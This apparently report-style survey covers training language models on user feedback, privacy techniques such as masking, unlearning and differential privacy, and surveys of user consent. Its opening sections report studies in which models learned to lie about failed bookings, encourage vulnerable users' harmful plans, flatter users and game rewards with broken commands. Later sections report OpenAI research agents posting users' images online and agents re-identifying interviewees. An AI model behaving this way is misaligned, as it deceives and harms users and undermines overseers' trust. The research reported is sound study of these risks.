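*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported a more extreme version of the problem in simulation five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ratings and repeated the process.

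The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. In the travel task, the booking tool failed, but the simulated user could not see this and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned an error. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

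At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this behaviour. The descriptions initially hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the model also targeted them without that hint.

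The attempted fixes had mixed results:

- **Adding safety data.** The researchers mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy, but the model did better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.
- **Filtering conversations.** Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

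These results are two years old and come from small models, although Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. More importantly, the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiments show what a model can learn from such users but not how common those users are.

#### Evidence from real ratings

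Later studies suggest that real people do reward some of this behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in ratings of Claude. The team, which included Anthropic employees, used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. It flagged those that might distort a person's beliefs, or in which a person left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. They also did so for conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they had not noticed that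 the beliefs were false. Ratings were lower where users had acted on Claude's advice or sent messages it had drafted, which they often regretted.

The people who click these buttons are not a random sample of users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, which barely changed the rate of problematic answers. A bias in raw clicks therefore does not necessarily carry over in full to a reward model built from other data.

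In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to train two small models to win over customers, voters and social media users. On most measures, harmful behaviour increased along with success. For one model, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but for the other it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The abstract's best-known comparison, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines results from two training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of sales pitches.

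#### Meta's live test

Meta has tested the approach on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a reply. They chose this signal partly because people who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, all rewarded for helpfulness and safety but with different weights on Love reactions, and randomly assigned users to them.

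| Weight on Love | Love reactions per 100,000 replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 100 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said it repeatedly in response to gibberish. Both trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a model trained to please users may do the most harm.

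The 28% increase is fairly reliable, but the smaller increase is not, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many. Han and colleagues say the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in their helpfulness score. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

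### Measured gains

Interaction data has also improved some models. GitHub and Cursor report gains in their own coding products. Academic and Meta researchers have used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (ETH Zurich and MIT) applied its method, which uses follow-up messages, to about 14,000 of these conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat to rewrite answers that users had complained about and to learn individual users' preferences.

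| Source of result | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, on its own product | Suggestions that programmers accept | Not published | Higher "in multiple languages"; no figures |
| Jackson and colleagues at Cursor, on their own product | Edits that remain in the user's code | Not published | Up 2.28% |
| Same | Dissatisfied follow-up messages | Not published | Down 3.13% |
| *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Qwen3-8B model | AI judge's preference (AlpacaEval) | 49.3% | 51.9% |
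| Same, smaller Qwen3-4B model | Same | 37.9% | 46.1% |
| Same, Qwen3-4B | Hard maths and coding prompts | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University | Average accuracy on four reasoning tests | 26.5% | 31.8% |

GitHub's statement about Microsoft employees' data, part of its case for changing its terms in 2026, is the weakest evidence. GitHub gave no figures and did not describe the comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gain was or whether customers would see it too. Programmers might also accept more suggestions because the suggestions have become shorter or more obvious.

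Cursor's figures come from an A/B test with real users, but its post doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error. It also doesn't make clear whether 2.28% is a relative change. If it is, and 80 of every 100 edits previously stayed in the code, for example, fewer than two more per 100 would stay now. The updated model also responded 10.3% faster. Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, its autocomplete feature, and called it "highly effective", but the post gives no figures for this.

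Jackson and colleagues report two problems with the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor changed the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they are trying to get work done. This is convincing for code, which often fails visibly, but less so for personal advice, since the users who tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update seemed to like it.

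The WildChat studies report proper baselines, but their gains are uneven. In the ETH Zurich and MIT study, scores for two versions of Olmo 3 changed by less than two percentage points on every test.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, one personalised method raised a model's AlpacaEval score from 20.9% to 77.9%. A version trained on the same users' prompts with a general reward model, which had no information about individual users, reached 77.0%, so personalisation added almost nothing on this test. It made more difference when an AI judge compared the answers with ChatGPT's originals for how well they suited a particular user. The personalised version won 61.0% of the time and the general one 52.7%. The gain on reasoning tests came from simulated users, who pointed out where a solution went wrong but did not correct it.

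Real feedback also needs a lot of cleaning. When Jin and colleagues trained on rewritten answers without filtering out poor ones, performance on their user-based test improved by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after filtering. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that some users praise a model for answering requests it should have refused. In their experiments, training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

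Across these experiments, feedback is most useful when developers use it to find mistakes and use a separate standard to judge which answers are better. Jin and colleagues used a reward model as that standard, but developers can also use code tests or expert judgement. Feedback causes more trouble when developers weight it heavily and then judge the result by more feedback. A company that trains on thumbs-ups therefore needs a measure of success that it doesn't use in training.

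### Consent and privacy

These scores do not depend on how a developer obtained the data. Cursor's gain would be the same whether its users had agreed to the training or had never noticed the setting. Most of the experiments on manipulation used simulated people, so they did not put any real user's privacy at risk.

WildChat offers indirect evidence that developers can learn from people who knowingly share their chats. Liu and colleagues explain that users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations. This arrangement is clearer than a default-on setting, and researchers improved several models with the chats. But the researchers did not compare these chats with data collected by default, and a small open model has more room for improvement than a leading chatbot.

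Better performance can also give developers a reason to collect more personal data. Jin and colleagues summarised each user's preferences from past conversations, which is a form of profiling. Their model also improved more when trained on data from 1,268 users than on the same amount of data from 10, which could encourage developers to draw on as many people as possible.

Sharma and colleagues' work is also a secondary use of feedback. They needed older conversations to study changes over a year, so they used rated chats, which Anthropic keeps longer than ordinary ones. Someone who clicked thumbs-down to report a coding error may have contributed to research on emotional dependence. The team used software to summarise groups of chats, and they stated that nobody viewed user data without permission. Thumbs-up rates and AlpacaEval scores do not measure how well such precautions work, or whether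 a trained model could repeat a user's address.

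## Tests of de-identification, deletion and privacy-preserving methods

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research systems had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites in 53 cases. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) described this as the company's first known security incident to affect user data. The incident tested de-identification in practice, because OpenAI had removed identifying details before the agents obtained the images.

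### How 53 images left OpenAI

The images came from accounts whose data OpenAI could use for training. Oduah (2026) wrote in *OpenAI admits AI agents posted ChatGPT users' images online in error* that the users had "authorized" this use, while Mills wrote that they had not opted out. OpenAI's training setting is on by default, so both descriptions could fit someone who had never seen the setting.

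OpenAI first removed account details, and a version of its Privacy Filter then removed names, contact details and account numbers, as Constantin reported. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company kept the images on its servers as training data. OpenAI's agents then sent them to image-hosting sites under unlisted links, which are hard to find but usually work for anyone who has them. By late September the hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was trying to have the rest taken down.

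Deleting a chat does not remove copies that OpenAI has already separated from the account, so the image could have been posted even if the user had deleted the original long before. The copy existed only because OpenAI had used the image for a second purpose.

OpenAI notified dozens of outside organisations whose websites its agents may have harmed or misused. It could not notify the people who had uploaded the images, because it says it cannot link the images back to accounts. Removing the account details prevented a stranger who found an image from also getting a username, but it left OpenAI without a way to identify the users it needed to warn. The company could let worried users submit a picture to be checked against the 53 images, though they would have to upload it again.

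OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents posted them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Oduah reported only that the incidents happened before OpenAI tightened its research security in August. The company did not name the hosting sites or tell reporters whether any image contained sensitive data. Most reports interpreted the figure of 53 as the number of images, but The Brussels Times noted that it could mean 53 users with several images each. OpenAI expected its review of the agents' activity to take months, so the total may rise.

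### What a privacy filter removes

OpenAI (2026) published a version of Privacy Filter in April, so outsiders can see how this kind of cleaning works. The model labels any passage in a text that belongs to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Software then replaces each labelled passage with a tag. In OpenAI's example, an email about a product launch loses its names, launch date and phone number but keeps its subject line, "Q2 Planning Follow-Up".

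According to OpenAI, the filter found 98% of the personal details in a standard test, a rate that would leave about 20,000 in every million unmasked. The filter can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. On one specialised task, its F1 score, which counts both missed details and wrongly masked ones, was 54%. The score rose to 96% after OpenAI trained the filter on examples from that field. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, and outsiders do not know how well that version performs on chats.

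The published filter works only on text, so it cannot mask a face or a house number in a photograph. It is unclear how OpenAI cleans images. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that personal details might remain in its training data.

A filter that removed every name would still leave other identifying details, such as a mention of chemotherapy in a small team's Slack messages. OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

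### Identifying people from the remaining text

AI agents with web search can now do much of the work of matching anonymous text to a person, which used to take skill and many hours. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about work and AI, conducted by an AI interviewer, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 125 scientists among the interviewees. One language model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Li manually checked the seven interviews with top-rated matches and confirmed the match for six. Some of the matched publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

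Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed to you". Someone who read that could reasonably have expected to remain anonymous.

Six out of 125 is a minimum, because nobody outside Anthropic has the real names needed to count the people Li missed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, gathered details from web pages these people had linked to, and had a model write an invented interview for each person. They removed all personal names, as well as companies and works that would identify the speaker. Human judges could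 not tell the invented interviews from real ones. Fifteen configurations of AI models then tried to name each interviewee, and the best five correctly named 47% to 48%.

The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. Wen and Li found that the six strongest configurations with web search were correct in 18% to 45% of all their answers, but in 89% to 97% of the answers they marked as high-confidence. An attacker could therefore use the ratings to discard most wrong guesses without checking them.

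Masking names did little to prevent identification. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews in which the models had identified the person and masked the remaining named entities, such as places and organisations. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

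These rates overstate the risk for most chatbot users, because the people tested had websites and had sought an audience. When Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviewees, they verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. Most chats are also shorter and less revealing than an interview about someone's career, though a long history of one person's chats might reveal more.

Heavier editing would protect people better but could make the text useless. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tests both effects on 53 of the real interviews. It measures whether an agent can still identify the person after a model has rewritten the transcript, and how much useful content survives. A developer faces the same tradeoff with Ana's chat. Changing the name of her medicine in the text would hide her better, but the model would then learn about the wrong medicine.

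### Memorisation

Three open-weight models in the AgentDoxx test named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees from their weights alone, without searching. Identifying people this way is different from reciting a training document, which researchers have studied for longer.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 came from the model's training data, including some that contained people's names and contact details. Two years later, a team that included Carlini recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries.

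More recent models can reproduce far longer texts. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford reported testing whether four commercial models would continue well-known books from their opening words. After the researchers bypassed its refusals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8%, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% before refusing to continue.

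In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in their training data about 1,000 times more often than one that occurred once. A user's chat would normally appear in a training set only once, so a model is much less likely to reproduce it than a famous novel, which appears on the web many times. The risk grows if a developer trains a model repeatedly on a small set of chats, or if a user pastes the same CV into dozens of conversations.

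The risk also depends on how the developer uses the chat. In 2024, Google researchers compared training methods for code completion and found that a model was much less likely to memorise examples used for reward modelling and reinforcement learning than examples it was trained to reproduce directly. On this evidence, Ana's thumbs-down carries less risk than a corrected copy of her conversation in a fine-tuning set.

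Outsiders cannot easily test how many users' chats a commercial model has memorised, because they do not have the chats to compare with its output. A developer can test this by planting invented secrets, known as canaries, among the training chats and later checking whether the model repeats them. Publishing the results would let users judge OpenAI's statement that its models do not keep copies of training data.

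### Deleting a record from a trained model

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights, $\theta_T$ for the weights after $T$ steps, and $\eta$ for the step size. The term $g_t(\theta_{t-1})$ is the correction the software calculates from the examples in step $t$ and the current weights.

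Suppose Ana's chat was among the examples in step 5. If the company deletes the chat from its database, $\theta_T$ stays the same. Subtracting the correction from step 5 would not fully remove the chat's influence either, because step 6 and every later step started from weights that the chat had already shifted, which affected their corrections too.

Retraining without the chat would remove its influence, but it is expensive and can make the new model memorise other people's details that the old one had not. Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues found this in 2025 when they removed some people's details from a training set and retrained. A cheaper design divides the data among several smaller models and combines their answers, so the developer has to retrain only one of them after a deletion request. Each model then learns from less data, and the design is poorly suited to a chatbot that depends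 on one large model.

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on a given record, without retraining it from scratch. One method trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training it on other text to preserve its general ability. TOFU, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2024, uses 200 fictional authors. Because a model can learn about these authors only from the test's own data, the researchers can compare an "unlearned" model with one that was never trained on that data. None of the methods they first tested came close to matching the model that was never trained on it.

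Other tests suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it:

- **Retraining on related facts.** In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models also recovered the others, which the retraining had not mentioned, reaching 88% of their original accuracy.
- **Compression.** Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. The models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. After the researchers stored the weights with less numerical precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure was 83%.

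In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues got better results by training a partly randomised copy of the model to imitate the version that had undergone unlearning. The copy resisted attempts to recover the removed information about as well as a model trained from scratch without it. But the method took 60% to 80% as much computation as training from scratch, so a developer could hardly use it for every deletion request.

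These experiments removed groups of facts or texts that the researchers could list. A single chat is harder to remove, because unlearning methods usually need the text the model is supposed to forget. If the company has already deleted Ana's chat or cannot find the de-identified copy of it, it doesn't know what to remove. The difficulty of removing data from a model helps explain why some regulators have ordered companies to destroy whole models.

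### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the result. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

$\Pr$ is the probability of a result, which depends on randomness the developer adds during training. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can change that probability, and a smaller value gives more privacy. $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding this limit.

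Let $D$ be the training data with Ana's chat, $D'$ the same data without it, and $S$ the set of models that would complete "Ana takes" with "lithium". Suppose training on $D'$ has a 1% chance of producing a model in $S$. If $\delta$ is negligible, training on $D$ has at most about a 1.1% chance of doing so when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and at most about a 7.4% chance when $\varepsilon$ is 2. This guarantee holds however much an attacker already knows about Ana, whereas name masking gets weaker as more information appears on the web.

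Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training steps. The software calculates a separate correction to the model for each example, shrinks any that are too large, sums them and adds random noise to the total. The shrinking limits each example's effect on the model, and the noise hides that effect.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with this method. Its guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion. To test for memorisation, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of training passages and checked whether it continued them correctly. Google detected no memorisation.

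The model performed much worse than Google's ordinary model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| Hard school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 26.5% | 38.4% |

Guessing would give about 25% on the science test. Google said VaultGemma performed about as well overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also learned from a larger model's outputs. But some loss on trivia is to be expected, because differential privacy discourages a model from learning anything that appears only once.

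VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If Ana's illness came up in three sequences, the effective $\varepsilon$ would be 6. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the inequality would no longer rule out a rise from 1% to 100%. To protect each person, a company that trained on chats would need to limit the combined effect of everything that person had written, which takes more noise or many more users. Google does this for the small models that predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard. These models learn from what people type, while the raw text stays on the phone.

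### Aggregate analysis with Clio

Developers sometimes need to know only what many users have in common. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, its system for finding these patterns. A model summarises each conversation and is told to leave out private details. Software groups similar summaries and drops groups with too few conversations or users. A model then describes each remaining group, and another model checks the descriptions for identifying information. An analyst might learn that many people ask about ending a lease, without seeing Ana's letter.

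Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented chats with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This result concerns the usefulness of Clio's summaries. Outsiders have since tested their privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information about a user from Clio's output.

Whether all of this information counts as a leak depends partly on how a leak is defined. Clio's instructions mention names, locations, phone numbers, addresses and other proper nouns, while the attack mostly targeted age, gender and diseases. *CLIOPATRA* argues that these personal details also count because Anthropic had promised broader privacy. That seems right, since Ana would care more about her diagnosis than about the name of her town. The attack also extracted proper nouns, so it worked even under the narrow definition.

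To protect privacy, Clio relies on instructions to models and on minimum group sizes, neither of which provides a mathematical guarantee. In 2025 Google researchers proposed Urania, a similar system that uses differential privacy but loses some detail.

Clio reduces how many chats employees need to read, but it also makes it easier to use chats for new purposes. A company that once needed weeks of reading to learn how users talk about their debts can now get a summary by changing a question. Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, and authorised staff can link the results of those searches to individual accounts. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where a user's mood worsened and group the cases by theme, to find faults in its models. It includes only chats that users' settings allow it to use for improving models, so opting out of training also excludes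 a chat from this analysis.

### Processing without a readable copy

All of these methods start with a chat that the company can read. Running the model on the user's own phone or computer avoids this, but the model has to be small. Another option is to use the device only to remove personal details from messages before sending them. OpenAI's published Privacy Filter is small enough to mask names this way.

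Confidential computing allows a large model to run on a company's servers while keeping the company's staff from reading the prompts. Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google and Meta announced their own in 2025. The details differ, but a typical request works like this:

1. The server's hardware sends the user's device a signed statement of which software it is running.
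2. The device checks this statement against a list of approved software, which outside researchers can inspect.
3. If the software is on the list, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the approved server can read it.
4. The server decrypts the prompt in protected memory, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and keeps no copy.

The protection that confidential computing offers depends on the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on protected systems built with recent Intel and AMD processors. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys. The attack requires physical access to the server, which would be hard for an outsider to get but easy for the company that owns the server, and confidential computing is supposed to keep that company out. The researchers did not test Apple's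 system, which uses Apple's own chips.

Homomorphic encryption needs no trusted hardware, because the server calculates with encrypted data and never decrypts it. It has so far been much too slow for large chatbots. Zero data retention is far easier to provide, but it protects less, because the company's systems process the prompt unencrypted and the customer relies on the company's promise not to store it.

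A company that cannot read chats cannot train on them or investigate complaints, and it has a harder time catching people who use the chatbot for fraud. It can regain some of these abilities by letting users choose to send it a particular conversation, as long as the button for doing so makes clear what it sends.

### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by how early they intervene. A company cannot reuse or leak a chat it never had, so preventing collection comes first. "Disclosure" means the release of chats or their contents to people who should not see them.

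| Rank | Method | Collection | New use | Identification | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model on the user's device | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents, unless someone breaks into the device |
| 2 | Confidential computing without storage | Prevents a readable copy | Prevents if the hardware holds | Prevents if the hardware holds | Prevents if the hardware holds |
| 3 | Zero data retention | No | Mostly, if the company keeps its promise | No, while the prompt is being processed | Leaves little to leak |
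| 4 | Differential privacy | No | No | Limits what a model reveals about one record | Protects the model's output, not stored chats |
| 5 | Aggregate analysis | No | No; may make new uses easier | Partly | Fewer people read chats; summaries can leak |
| 6 | Masking identifiers | No | No | Weakly | Makes a leak less harmful |
| 7 | Machine unlearning | No | No | Weakly | May suppress an answer after the fact |

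Exposure notification would belong near the top because it never created a central list of contacts.

Differential privacy ranks above masking because its guarantee doesn't weaken as search tools improve. For the 53 images, however, masking was more useful than differential privacy would have been. The agents took stored files, which differential privacy in training would have left unchanged, while removing the account details kept those details from being posted with the pictures. A developer that stores chats for training therefore needs to protect the files and the model separately, and to delete the files once they are no longer needed for training.

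## Surveys and experiments on what users know and choose

A training opt-out protects only people who know that a company may train on their chats, find the setting and understand what it does. Surveys suggest that most chatbot users do not know the setting exists.

### What users know

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 chatbot users, going through their old chats with them and asking whether they had worried about what they shared or tried to protect themselves. The users repeatedly had to trade privacy against usefulness and convenience. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) report that many users wrongly assumed a chatbot works like a search engine, and that training seemed too abstract to worry about. Some early users avoided opting out of training because they would lose their chat history.

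Later surveys measured how common this lack of knowledge is. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 UK adults who used them at least monthly. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* covered 1,944 US adults in June 2026, including people who do not use AI. DuckDuckGo offers a private chat service, so it benefits if people distrust other chatbots.

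| Survey | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Does your chatbot's company use your inputs to build a better version? | Yes 35.8%; no 10.5%; don't know 53.8% |
| Grosse and Ebert | Can you opt out of this? | Yes 14.1%; no 9.4%; don't know 76.5% |
| Malki and colleagues | Had you heard of companies training models on users' chats? | Yes 75.8% |
| Malki and colleagues | Did you know that you could opt out? | Yes 28.9% |
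| Malki and colleagues | Have you opted out? | Yes 7.1% |
| DuckDuckGo | Did you know that most chatbots train on chats by default? | No or unsure 53% |

The two British surveys used different questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how many people know of training. Grosse and Ebert asked people about the company behind their own chatbot. Malki and colleagues explained what model training was, then asked whether people had heard of it being done. Someone can read about training in the news without connecting it to the chatbot they use. "No" may also have been the right answer for some people in Grosse and Ebert's survey, since two thirds of respondents used chatbots at work and some may have had business accounts that were excluded from training.

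People who know about the opt-out switch may still misunderstand it. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings page and asked what opting out would do. Correct answers came from 54%, who said it would stop future training but not remove what the model had already learned from their chats. Another 36% thought it would do both, and 10% thought it would do nothing. When asked about deleting all their chats, 43% expected the model to lose within days what it had learned from them.

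*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports how people who turn to chatbots for emotional support reacted to different privacy controls. Of those shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one in such conversations. Participants' odds of being more willing to use a chatbot were about 69% lower with a training opt-out than with a way to delete chats. Participants were most often confused about how training works. Some also described feeling betrayed, perhaps because the opt-out showed them that their chats were being used for training.

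### Which uses people accept

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each. In every scenario, someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations with an organisation such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company. Seven details varied at random, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user knew. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 37.6.

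Ratings were about four points lower when nobody had informed the user than when someone had asked for consent in advance. Informing users scored almost the same as asking for their consent. Ratings were two points lower when personal details remained in the chats. The purpose made no detectable difference, whether it was training future models, personalising advertisements or fighting terrorism.

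People do care about purpose, since their answers elsewhere in the survey depended on it. They were fairly willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history for more personalised answers (62.9 out of 100), but much less willing to have it used to make their social media posts more popular (26.6). In the scenarios, participants may have reacted mostly to their chats having gone to another organisation. None of the scenarios described a chatbot company training on chats it already held. The comparison between informing users and asking them is also weak, because the scenarios described the user as "asked for consent" without giving the user's answer.

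Malki and colleagues found that participants' concern varied widely with how a company used their chats. Only 9% were quite or very concerned about training, and 74% were slightly or not at all concerned. But 52% were quite or very concerned about targeted health advertising, and 59% about a company selling predictions of their financial behaviour to credit agencies. Concern was also higher about memorisation (30%) than about training, although memorisation is a consequence of training. Some people who said they did not mind training may therefore not have known what it can lead to.

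Other surveys found more opposition. DuckDuckGo reported that 58% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI training on their conversations. In Germany, the Gallup Institute asked 1,000 Meta users about the company's plan to train on their data, including public posts and photos. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that almost 75% had heard of the plan but only 7% wanted it. noyb opposes the plan, and people who do not want it may still tolerate it. The result shows, however, that people can expect a company to use their data without favouring it.

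### What changes when the default changes

Surveys cannot show what the same users would do under a different default. The closest field data come from phone apps and websites.

Before April 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps unless the user had turned tracking off in the phone's settings. Apple then introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires each app to ask first and the user to choose between "Allow Tracking" and "Ask App Not to Track". In *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) analysed billions of advertisement views in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple advertising traffic that companies could track fell from 73% to 18%.

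The 18% is not the share of people who said yes. Apple does not let apps ask minors or people who have turned off all such requests, and some apps never ask anyone. Suppose that 90% of traffic comes from adults, 80% of them accept requests, apps ask half of those, and half of the people asked agree. The trackable share is then

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 18\%.$$

With these invented figures, half of the people who faced the choice agreed to tracking.

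A training setting differs from Apple's prompt in several ways:

- The prompt interrupts the user and requires an answer, while a training switch may sit in a menu that the user never opens.
- Apple enforces a refusal by withholding the device's advertising identifier from the app. A chatbot company holds the chats and has to enforce the refusal against itself.
- The prompt covers tracking across different companies' apps. A company can still follow people across its own apps without it, which is closer to a chatbot company training on its own users' chats.
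- Someone who refuses tracking later stops most of its effect, but a trained model keeps what it learned.

Apple's figures therefore show that a default can matter a great deal, but not how many chatbot users would opt in to training. The design of the question matters too. Kraft and colleagues cite field experiments with cookie banners on a German shopping site, in which between 4% and 42% of visitors responded, depending on the banner. Of those who responded, 67% to 83% accepted cookies.

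Defaults can also protect data. A website can tell AI developers' crawlers not to use its pages for training, usually through a robots.txt file. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. On platforms that opted sites out by default, 60% to 95% of sites had the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on themselves. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, appears to have added the opt-out to its customers' sites within about a month in 2026, and only about 1% of its shops explicitly permitted all uses.

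Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", because a platform sends the signal on the owner's behalf. This was not a randomised experiment, since the owners chose their platforms, and nobody asked them what they wanted. Still, counting all the Shoptet shops as opponents of AI training would be as wrong as counting everyone with a default-on chatbot account as a supporter.

### Why participation does not measure agreement

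Suppose two chatbot companies each have 1,000 users and turn training on by default. At each company, 70 users object and opt out, close to the 7% that Malki and colleagues found. The companies differ only in how many users have seen the setting.

| Users | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the setting and agree | 400 | 100 |
| Saw the setting, object and opt out | 70 | 70 |
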